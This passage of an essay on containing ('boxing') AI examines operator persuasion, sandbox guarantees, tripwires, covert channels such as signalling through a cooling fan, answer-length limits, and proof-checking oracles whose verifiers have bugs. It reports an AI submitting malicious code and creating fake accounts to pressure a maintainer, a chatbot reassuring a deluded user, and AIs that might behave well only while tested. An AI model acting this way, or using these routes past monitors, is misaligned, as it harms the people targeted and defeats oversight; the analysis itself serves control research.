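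Persuasion also fades, and corrections can undo it. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* kept 36 to 42 percent of their original change in opinion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. People who talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more, than people whose model argued against one. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief.

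The company could use this result by having someone else talk to the operator after each session. The correction has to come before she acts, because she can't take back a recipe she has already sent to the laboratory.

### Months of conversation

Nine-minute trials don't test the effect of a long relationship, which may be the AI's best opportunity. The gatekeeper who lost to a housemate imagined playing the role for eight hours every day.

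Some people become attached to chatbots. Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that about 0.07 percent (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them would have had the same problems without ChatGPT.

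Individual cases show more clearly how a long conversation can go wrong. In 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to government agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him. He stopped believing it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

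There is no sign that ChatGPT was trying to get Brooks to do anything. Its training had rewarded replies that users liked, and this was enough to keep him talking and get him to contact the authorities. An AI that chose its words to produce a particular action could presumably influence someone equally receptive at least as much. Brooks also asked for a check, as a careful operator should, but at first he asked the system that had misled him.

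These cases were found among hundreds of millions of users, so they don't show what would happen to a typical person. A longer campaign doesn't always work better. In the eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, AI had little effect on people's political views. A company with only one operator could choose someone stable, but it couldn't be sure that she would stay stable after a year of talking to the AI.

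### How developers test for manipulation

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a model persuade another model. OpenAI has used a game called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests on both people and models. In the tests on models, one model tries to reverse another's opinion on a controversial topic or change how it would vote. Tests between models can show that a model has learned to use persuasive tactics, which the tool described in *Among Them* sorts into 25 types. But a model that plays the target doesn't get lonely or tired after months of work, and it may give in to arguments that a person would ignore.

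Developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the gravest risks. OpenAI used to track it alongside dangers such as biological weapons, and in 2024 rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, for example by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

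Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This definition covers people using a model against other people on a large scale, so an AI that persuaded a single operator to let it out might never reach the threshold.

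A model can also pressure people during a test of something else. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an October 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test the institute ran in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

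A test designed for a box would measure whether operators break their own rules. The company could have volunteers work with the AI for several weeks, pay them well for following a written procedure, and count how many broke it. If none of 300 volunteers did, the company could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The estimate would apply only to that AI, to people like the volunteers and to conversations of that length, and only if the AI had tried as hard in the test as it would later. An AI that suspected it was being tested might behave perfectly with all 300 volunteers and wait for the real operator.

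## Isolating the machine and rationing its contact with people

A company can't tell from tests alone whether its AI is safe or is only behaving well until it deals with the real operator. Proponents of containment therefore assume the AI is unsafe and try to build a box that would hold it. They have to harden the machine and decide how much the AI may communicate to people, in what form and how often.

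### What the machine must guarantee

Babcock and colleagues start from a circular problem. Developers want to test an AI before they trust it, but a test is already a form of contact. A box for testing therefore has to protect the evidence as well as keep the AI in. Slides on the subject by Babcock list what it should guarantee:

- The computers run only the code that their owners chose, and only where they chose to run it.
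- Nothing enters or leaves through an unexpected channel.
- Log files and debugging information are accurate.
- Tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious, work reliably.
- Engineers can repeat any run exactly.
- A reset returns the system to a clean state.
- One test cannot affect another.

Several of these have little to do with escape. Suppose the company resets its oracle every evening so that it can't learn about the operator over time. If the oracle could store notes in hardware that the reset doesn't reach, it would know her better each day, while the company believed it remembered nothing about her.

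In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues recommend building the box from different kinds of existing security tools, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the others. They weren't sure what to do about graphics processors, which do most of the calculation in modern AI but need complicated driver software with deep access to the hardware. Newer designs try to deal with an AI that studies its own box. One of them, Guillotine, which the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, adds new kinds of isolation to a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. It does so because a rogue AI might examine the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it.

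Unplugging the network doesn't close every channel. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Something outside would have to pick up the signal, so the company could ban phones and microphones from the room, but that wouldn't close covert channels that nobody has thought of.

How much containment developers will accept depends on what they think they are building. Babcock and colleagues distinguish three grades. Light containment, which includes firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes, is convenient enough for people who don't expect a breakthrough. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as a second team of supervisors who practise with drills. Heavy containment is the only grade meant for a superintelligence, and it requires a strong theoretical reason to think that no one could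 get around it. Their examples include putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible and allowing only a few yes-or-no answers. They expect heavy containment to be out of the question in a competitive race, because anyone who used it would fall behind.

When a tripwire goes off, someone reads the log to find out why, so an AI that expected this could use the log to send that person a message. Babcock and colleagues suggest that tripwires may need to censor the details of what happened. They also warn that developers might ignore or switch off a tripwire that seems to raise too many false alarms.

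### Mistakes in setting up the box

Containment can fail because of a simple setup mistake, even if the AI never plans an escape or persuades anyone to let it out. Suppose a company tests how well its AI can break into computers, and tells it that all the targets are simulated. If someone misconfigures the test and leaves it connected to the internet, the AI could break into a real company's system while doing what the testers asked.

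Developers also leave some connections in place on purpose. According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they train AIs on internet-connected computers and let them run code, and the limits they set on that code regularly fail.

Someone could misconfigure a test, which is a reason to prefer crude physical measures to settings. If a computer has no network hardware, nobody can connect it to the internet by getting a setting wrong.

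The same risk counts against some proposals to feed the AI false facts about the outside world, or keep it in a simulation, to make escape harder to plan. An AI that thinks its surroundings are simulated has less reason to be careful with them, and the people in charge, rather than the AI, may be mistaken.

### Layers of defence and a limited number of questions

If any single barrier can fail, the obvious response is to use several. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collects more than 50 containment ideas and arranges them like the defences of a nuclear power plant. (A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has been cooperating starts to work against its owners.) He has four levels:

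1. Design the AI so that it fails safely.
2. Limit its abilities, above all its ability to improve itself, and install circuit breakers that stop it at the first sign of a treacherous turn.
3. Isolate it from the outside world.
4. Prepare ways to stop it if it gets out.

If each level failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

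Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's objection to calculations of this kind, that an AI capable enough to get through one level may be capable enough to get through all of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI can defeat every level. The overall risk is then at least 5 percent, about 500 times the figure above, and adding more levels of the same kind barely changes it.

An AI could also get past several levels at once by winning the trust of an operator who can reset the circuit breakers, widen the AI's access and overrule the alarm. Turchin would have more than one person make these decisions, which helps only if the others don't simply take the operator's word for it.

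His second proposal is to use the AI rarely. A self-driving car makes billions of decisions, so its error rate has to be tiny. An oracle might be worth building for a thousand answers. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all thousand safely is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90 percent. To bring the total risk below 1 percent, the company would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per question, or it could keep the original rate and ask only 100 questions.

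The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure the rate. It also assumes that every question carries the same independent risk, whereas an AI waiting for an opportunity would behave well until the question that suited it best. Turchin suggests saving questions by having the oracle write a narrow program, such as one that searches for drugs, and using that instead. This takes only one question, but the answer is software that someone will run, so it may carry as much risk as the thousand answers it replaces.

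Turchin thinks his boxing measures could give a relatively high chance of containing an AI of about human level, and might keep it from becoming a superintelligence. He doesn't think they would contain a superintelligence. He puts the chance that isolation would stop a malevolent AI at about 10 percent, and considers an AI with an IQ of 1,000, if the scale went that high, too dangerous to run even once.

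### Rules for the conversation

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to repair Chalmers's leakproof design by proposing a protocol for communicating with a confined superintelligence. The protocol grades communication by how much information may pass in and out, from free conversation to no communication at all, which would make the AI useless. Yampolskiy favours a level near the strict end, where people ask only questions they could eventually have answered themselves and the AI picks from a few fixed answers. He hopes this will delay the harm rather than permanently solve the problem.

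Limiting the AI's output restricts what it can do to the operator, and limiting its input restricts what it can learn about her.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even in that case. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps and social engineering among the dangers, and adds that people may come to depend on the oracle. Dependence doesn't fit any of the three routes of influence. A company that has built its business around the oracle's answers will find every restriction expensive and may relax the rules one at a time, even if the AI never asks it to.

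The rules that people have proposed each narrow some of the three routes and leave others open:

| Rule | What it narrows | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Direct stimulus effects, faked footage and voices | No images or speech |
| No two-way dialogue | Persuasion that adapts to her reactions | No follow-up questions |
| Fixed question formats | Persuasion by argument, most invented evidence | No explanations |
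| Session limits | Persuasion that builds up over time | Slower work |
| Several operators | Persuasion, and false pictures if each has separate evidence | More staff and longer delays |
| Withheld information about people | Persuasion and fakes made for a particular person | An AI that understands less of what people want |

Restricting the AI to **text only** is probably the best trade-off between safety and usefulness, because useful outputs such as a battery recipe are text anyway. But the AI can still persuade people almost as well, and it can still fabricate experimental results. Turchin thinks a thin text channel adds some safety, "but not much".

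**A ban on dialogue** would remove only part of an AI's ability to persuade. In the British trial with nearly 77,000 participants, typed conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model, so the fixed message kept about 66 to 71 percent of the effect. The ban could seriously hurt the company, since a chemist who doesn't understand an instruction couldn't ask what it means and might guess. But it would also stop an AI from tuning its approach to one person over hundreds of exchanges, which nine-minute trials don't measure.

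**Fixed formats** go further. The company could replace the AI's prose with a form that has eight lines, each with one of 1,000 listed chemicals and one of 100 possible amounts. The AI then has no room for an appeal or a threat. It can still fill in the form in

(1,000 × 100)⁸ = 10⁴⁰

ways, far too many for anyone to check in advance. So the rule protects the operator's judgement quite well and does much less about what the mixture might do. (An answer of only a few bits is a different case, because people can consider every possible reply.)

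**Session limits** work best when the AI's memory is reset between sessions. If the AI keeps its memory, ten half-hour sessions give it about the same opportunity to influence the operator as five hours at a stretch, and the operator has time between sessions to get used to it. If the reset works, the AI has to start again with a stranger each time, although the operator remembers the earlier sessions and may already trust it. Turchin also suggests delaying the AI's messages and the operator's actions to give people time to think. The delay matters little for a question about batteries, but it is a serious drawback when someone consults the AI during an emergency.

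**Several operators** can make things better or worse, depending on who may act. Suppose each of three people has a one in ten chance of giving in. If any of them can open the door alone, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

so the company has nearly tripled its risk by hiring two more people. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, as long as they make up their minds independently. They probably won't if they have the same training and read the same reply. An argument that works on anyone with that training leaves the risk near one in ten. A better arrangement is to give the power to act to somebody who never reads the AI's prose.

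**Withholding information** from a confined AI is more feasible than it looks, according to Babcock and colleagues, because researchers control everything it learns from. Secrecy is usually a poor defence in other settings because attackers can study a system from outside. The sensitive material includes personal details about the staff, manuals for the AI's own hardware and books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship. However, an AI has to learn what people value to serve them well, and the same knowledge is useful for manipulating them. Babcock and colleagues expect this conflict to weaken the defence.

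It is too late to hide human psychology from today's language models, so the company could withhold only facts about the particular operator. The British trial suggests this would help little in a short conversation, because models given a few facts about the participant were less than half a point more persuasive. Withholding such facts might help more over a year.

The rules also need safeguards against operators who might break them. Turchin proposes written codes to govern everything an operator does, and a narrow AI to watch operators for changes in emotion, drowsiness and unauthorized access to data. He admits that institutions that watch their staff closely have had prominent failures, citing Edward Snowden. Constant watching might also drive away some of the steady people the company would most like to hire.

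### Running the AI under encryption

In 2010, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the SmartVault analysis, suggested running the AI in encrypted form, a much stronger kind of isolation. He wanted to address the worry that a superintelligence could affect the world merely by running, since every computer gives off heat and radio waves.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage, but you have to decrypt the data before you can compute on it. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, described a fully homomorphic scheme, which lets someone without the key run any computation on the encrypted data and get an encrypted result.

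A toy version can do addition, using the numbers from 0 to 99 and starting again at 0 after 99. To have a stranger add 3 and 5 without learning either, you add a secret number to each. If the secret numbers are 57 and 33, the stranger receives 60 and 38 and returns 98. You subtract 57 + 33 = 90 and get 8. The stranger has done the sum correctly but could not have known what the numbers were. Gentry's scheme is far more complicated because it has to work for every computation, including running an AI.

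In outline, Christiano's box works like this:

1. Encrypt the AI and whatever data it needs, and run it well away from the secret key.
2. Let the AI write an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. After a fixed time, delete the AI.
4. Run a checking program on the encrypted answer and decrypt only the verdict, which is a single bit.
5. If the answer fails, decrypt nothing else.

Christiano imagined asking the AI to design a successor that the checker could certify as friendly. If the design passed, people would run the successor under encryption too and decrypt only its output. He conceded that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult, and offered the scheme mainly as a general way to quarantine dangerous code.

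The encryption hides the AI's activity from everything around it. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell an encrypted superintelligence from an encrypted program of the same size that does nothing interesting. If the AI could put a message into the noise of the cooling fan, anyone listening could tell which of the two programs was running, and would have broken the encryption. So if the encryption is sound, the covert channel can't exist. This argument is unusually good for this subject because it doesn't require a list of all the channels.

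The encryption is secure only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and the computer that handles the key might leak it. The known schemes were also very slow when Christiano wrote, and an AI that takes years to answer is much less useful. A later LessWrong post, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, describes one person's attempt, begun in 2023, to build a safer version. With perfect secrecy, the encryption would not depend on hard problems, because even unlimited computing power could not recover the contents.

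But the encryption hides only the process. If the answer passes the check, somebody decrypts it, and the operator reads the same recipe or argument she would have read on an ordinary screen. Christiano acknowledged that even when an answer must be a correct solution, an AI that can choose among several solutions has some influence over us. The box hinders persuasion only by ensuring that the AI no longer exists when its message arrives, so it can't see how the operator reacts and try again.

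### Alice's hands

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if every barrier worked perfectly, their imagined gatekeeper, Alice, would be acting for the AI when she carried out plans she didn't understand. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they conclude that her employers have to choose between safety and usefulness, because people want a superintelligence for inventions that no human could produce. They compare checking such an invention to examining a machine built by aliens with a strong reason to trick you.

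The rules for conversation do little to solve this problem. Suppose Alice reads only one plain-text message a year, with four sensible colleagues, and never changes her mind about anything. The AI can still affect the world through her group if the message is a blueprint that they build without being able to understand it.

A natural reply is that usefulness and understanding both come in degrees. Alice's employers could decide to act only on what their own chemists can explain. They might ask why an existing battery loses capacity and get an explanation the chemists can follow, along with an experiment that uses familiar materials, which could save them years of work. They would give up the inventions nobody can follow. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will build a superintelligence to get those inventions, but a company can do very well without them. The companion paper to *Thinking inside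 the box* partly supports this view, since it calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" while denying that they are particularly safe.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares show that nobody can have both the full benefits of a superintelligence and a guarantee of safety, which doesn't mean that every smaller benefit carries the full risk. But an explanation the chemists can follow could still be false, or the AI could leave out something important. The employers would also have to reject answers they don't understand, including those that look most valuable, while less scrupulous competitors may accept them.

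Making each question safer can also raise the total risk, because people may then ask more questions. If a box makes each question ten times safer, and its owners feel safe enough to ask thirty times as many, the chance of a disaster roughly triples, as long as the risks are small. A ration of questions would prevent this if the owners kept to it. They would do best to set the ration before they switch the AI on, when they haven't yet become used to having its answers.

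## Answers too short or too checkable to manipulate anyone

A company that limits how many questions it asks the AI can also limit the length of each answer. An answer of n bits selects one of at most 2ⁿ messages. If n is small, people can write all of those messages before they switch the AI on, think through what they would do on receiving each one, and remove any that worry them. The AI can then send only messages on the list, however capable it is, and this limit doesn't depend on a theory of the human mind.

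Suppose the company's chemists have picked eight electrolytes they know how to mix safely, and want to know which to test first. The AI sets three switches, and a separate machine prints the matching name. Three bits are too few to convey an argument, a threat or a fake photograph. A hostile AI could still pick the worst of the eight, but the chemists might have tested that one first anyway.

An answer of only a few bits can be very useful. Ten bits can identify one candidate in a list of 1,024. If each candidate took a month to test, testing them all would take about 85 years, while confirming a correct answer would take one month.

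Unfortunately, the list doubles with every added bit. The table shows how many working years of 2,000 hours one person would need to spend a minute considering each possible answer.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time to consider them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 bits | 32 | about half an hour |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about 9 years |
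| 30 bits | about 1.1 billion | about 9,000 years |

A hundred reviewers could check the 20-bit list in about a month. The eight-line recipe form carries about 133 bits, which allows too many possible answers for any number of reviewers to check.

Designers also have to count everything else that the AI can vary. If it can answer yes or no at any second within an hour, the operator could receive 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 signals, which is nearly 13 bits instead of one. Refusing to answer adds another possibility. A machine that holds each answer until a fixed time, and prints "no" if none has arrived, prevents the AI from signaling through timing or refusal. Repeated questions are harder to handle because their bits add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million sequences, and if the operator chooses each question based on the previous answers, nobody will have worked out in advance where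 all the sequences lead.

### What an adversary gains by choosing

When a list is too long to review, people might test a random sample of it instead. To see how far that can be trusted, suppose that a program outside the AI's control drafts messages at random, and that one draft in a million would lead the operator to do something harmful. The AI may pick one of N drafts to send. Assume that it wants to do harm and always recognises a harmful draft. It succeeds if at least one of the N is harmful, which has probability

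1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

With 10 bits of choice, N is 1,024 and the AI's chance of success is about 0.1 percent. With 20 bits, N is about a million and the chance is about 65 percent. With 30 bits, the AI is practically certain to succeed.

In general, n bits of choice can multiply the chance of a harmful message by at most 2ⁿ. This limit holds even if the drafts resemble one another, though the 65 percent figure assumes that they are independent. Both results assume that the AI can't influence the source of the drafts and that the harm rate stays the same while it chooses. If the AI writes its own drafts, a low rate of harm among random messages is no evidence about the message the operator will read. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the true rate may well be higher for a tired operator than for a fresh one.

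### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the short list into a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume a worst case in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and could produce at least one output that would eventually get it released. They guard against this by leaving every such output off L, the list of permitted answers. In the most extreme version, the AI answers a single question with yes or no, and they think either word is highly unlikely to get it released.

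For an oracle that can express more, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This is weaker than reading the whole list, because nobody knows that length. Even a very short answer can be dangerous, depending on the question. "Yes" is a harmless reply to most questions, but not to "Should we connect you to the internet?"

The AI in this design tries to earn as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that people or a program assign to its answer. If L is a list of company shares and the question is which will do best next week, the reward for an answer o could be

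R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares and r(o) is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. With eight shares, the best earns 1, the third best earns 5/7 and the worst earns 0.

Other questions have no such ready-made ranking. If people ask which of several research projects to fund, they will never see how the unfunded ones would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the AI's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice did. That judgement can be entirely subjective.

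They also warn against questions whose answers help make themselves true. If investors buy whatever share the AI names, its price rises, and the AI has caused the outcome more than predicted it. The question about electrolytes doesn't have this problem, since an electrolyte performs the same whether or not an AI recommended it.

The reward must also be episodic, meaning it depends only on what happens before the next question. An AI that cared about later rewards could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. Splitting an answer between separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people trust any 5-bit message, so they ask one oracle for the first half of a 10-bit answer and another for the second half. They have vetted two lists of 32 messages but may receive any of 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would check and reward the first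 half before asking for the second, which is possible only when half an answer means something by itself.

Yudkowsky raised a different worry about short answers in a dialogue between one speaker who proposes tighter and tighter boxes and another who finds holes in them. The first speaker suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The second replies that a hostile AI would name whichever policy gave hostile AIs a better chance later on. The counting bound still holds, because people wrote both policies and the AI can do no worse than pick the worse one. But if the two policies lead to very different futures, even a one-bit answer can have enormous consequences. Short answers limit the ways an AI can influence people but not how much depends on the answer, so the list of possible answers should contain only options that people could live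 with if an enemy were choosing.

### Showing each person only a small piece

Christiano proposed limiting what each person reads instead of what the AI writes. He was thinking of people who supervise an AI and so have to look at material that may contain an attack, by which he means a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly. He called the task of making a group harder to attack than any of its members security amplification. The argument in Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* goes roughly like this:

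1. Measure the complexity of a question by how rarely it would turn up if a well-meaning person thought up questions at random. A question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.
2. Estimate the complexity of the simplest question that would work as an attack on one careful person.
3. Have the group split every complicated question into simpler ones, and split those again, until the pieces are too simple to divide.
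4. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, nobody in the group ever sees an attack.
5. Treat the whole group as a single member of a larger group and repeat, so that a successful attack has to be more and more complex.

Splitting a question doesn't automatically make it simpler by this measure. The pieces are simpler only if many different questions could produce the same piece, so that each piece reveals little about the original question. Christiano calculates that if each question is split into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

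He would have people search for attacks to estimate how large a set of questions can get before it contains one. One person who tries a question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people get through 2 million. Testers who deliberately probe for weaknesses might find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thinks a team could test the equivalent of 100 million questions. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but he doesn't know at what size between those the attacks would start.

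Those figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explanation of Christiano's approach, that is between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey picture.

The figures are one researcher's intuition, but a test would support a firmer statement. If 100 million random questions contained no attack on a certain person, one could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million questions from the same source would be attacks on her. An adversary with 10 bits of choice among those questions would then succeed at most about once in 33,000 tries. With 25 bits of choice, the upper limit on the success rate reaches 100 percent, so the test provides no guarantee.

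A person who is allowed to receive only a limited set of messages is in effect a lookup table, because someone could record her response to each message and use the record in her place. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that if you doubt that many copies of such a table could do some task together, you should also doubt that people working under these restrictions could.

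Some tasks clearly can't be split into small parts. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he takes from Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety. A good translator has learned patterns from thousands of sentences. She can't write these patterns down, so she can use them only by reading a whole sentence. If nobody may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. If the task is split far enough, the group doing it no longer knows any French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes that such a group could still learn to use outside experts safely.

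Other tasks are easier to divide than one would expect. In a game that Christiano tried three times, two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If challenged, he says that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), automated proof-checkers let people break up a math problem, solve the parts separately and put them back together knowing that each is correct.

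Even when a task can be divided, safe pieces may not add up to a safe whole. Christiano imagines the group splitting a request into "What does the user want?" and "What would best achieve that?" Neither question is an attack, but answering the second means optimizing hard for whatever the first answer was, including any mistakes in it. Yudkowsky compares this to a system that answers questions in Chinese although no step in it understands Chinese. The whole can understand even though its parts don't, and he sees no reason why good intentions in the parts should carry over to the whole.

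These methods would have mixed results in the locked room. A group could probably check a long battery calculation a few numbers at a time, but judging whether a research plan makes sense seems harder to split up, as translation is.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky's two speakers keep narrowing the box until they reach what he calls the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. The oracle works like this:

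1. People choose a theorem and write it in a formal language. The AI has no say in the choice.
2. The AI searches for a proof and sends whatever it finds to a sealed machine.
3. A verifier in that machine checks every step.
4. The machine outputs 1 if the proof is valid and ends with the chosen theorem, and 0 otherwise. It does so at a time that people fixed beforehand.
5. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the machine and the proof inside it.

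People never read what the AI wrote. They see only the verifier's output, which is 1 if it accepts the AI's proof and 0 otherwise. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms. A 0 is much less informative, because the theorem may be false or too difficult, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. So a hostile AI can turn a 1 into a 0, but not the reverse. An AI able to prove 20 theorems could produce any of about a million patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold.

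The sceptical speaker concedes that the complete system might be safe but objects that it's useless. He says researchers at MIRI rarely have an exact theorem that lacks only a proof, because most of their work is thinking up what to prove. If they had had such an oracle from the start, he says, their field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, while some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead. Arbital similarly objects that nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain prespecified theorems have proofs.

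The hopeful speaker proposes letting the AI suggest the theorems too, by asking it to outline a framework for designing AIs and to prove something about that framework. This alarms the sceptic, because every theorem could be true while the framework contained a flaw that let an AI take over after people built it. The verifier confirms that the chosen statement is true, but people have to guess why the AI chose it. The AI would also have a vast number of statements to choose from. A statement of 200 symbols from an alphabet of 30 can take about 10²⁹⁵ forms. Only a small fraction of them would make sense, be true and have a proof the AI could find, but that would still leave far more than anyone could review.

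### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The hopeful speaker wanted to ask the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. This 1859 conjecture is about the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written by hand. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because, he explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

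A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Mathematicians could then rely on the theorem because a verifier had accepted the proof, before anybody had fully understood the argument. This closely resembles a use of the provability oracle, except that Alpöge guided Claude through months of work and anyone can download the proof. The episode is therefore good evidence that an AI can answer such questions, but no evidence about how safe it would be to box one this way.

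The Riemann proof shows that a bare verdict can be valuable. Mathematicians have published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and a single verdict of 1 turns all of these into theorems. But Yudkowsky's sceptic had already granted that the oracle could advance mathematics a great deal. He objected that this wouldn't help with dangerous AI, and the Riemann proof doesn't answer that objection.

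An untrusted AI could help verify software by proving theorems about it. The statement "this program never writes outside its own memory" can be a theorem, and engineers know they want it before anyone proves it. They could write the sandbox for a boxed AI themselves, state the properties it must have, and let an untrusted AI supply only the proofs. This would not save the world, but it would make a better box, and the channel would still carry one bit per theorem.

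In 2026 Claude carried out a project of roughly this kind. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every step of every proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The people who checked the Riemann proof used con-leche, the official kernel and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

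### When the verifier has a flaw

The AI's proof is an input to the verifier, so the AI could attack the verifier through it. On 25 July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which he had made with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel and got past nanoda through an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after they received a clear report.

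Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had yet used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so the two accounts are compatible. They suggest that a second checker helps, but less than it would if its failures were fully independent of the kernel's.

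Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He still thinks the rise in discovered bugs made verified checkers necessary, because AI models became very good at finding bugs.

Con-leche removes programming mistakes in the checker itself, but the compiler that turns it into a runnable program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A proof could exploit a compiler bug to pass both versions only if both compilers had that bug.

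A flaw of the Collatz kind would be serious but limited for the provability oracle. An AI that could prove a contradiction could prove anything, so it would fully control the answer, but the answer would still be only one bit. It would be much worse if a malformed proof could take over the verifying machine and make it do something other than print a digit. The people who checked the Riemann proof guarded against this by running their checkers on an inert export of the proof, which hostile code in the original files couldn't affect.

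### What people get from reading the proof

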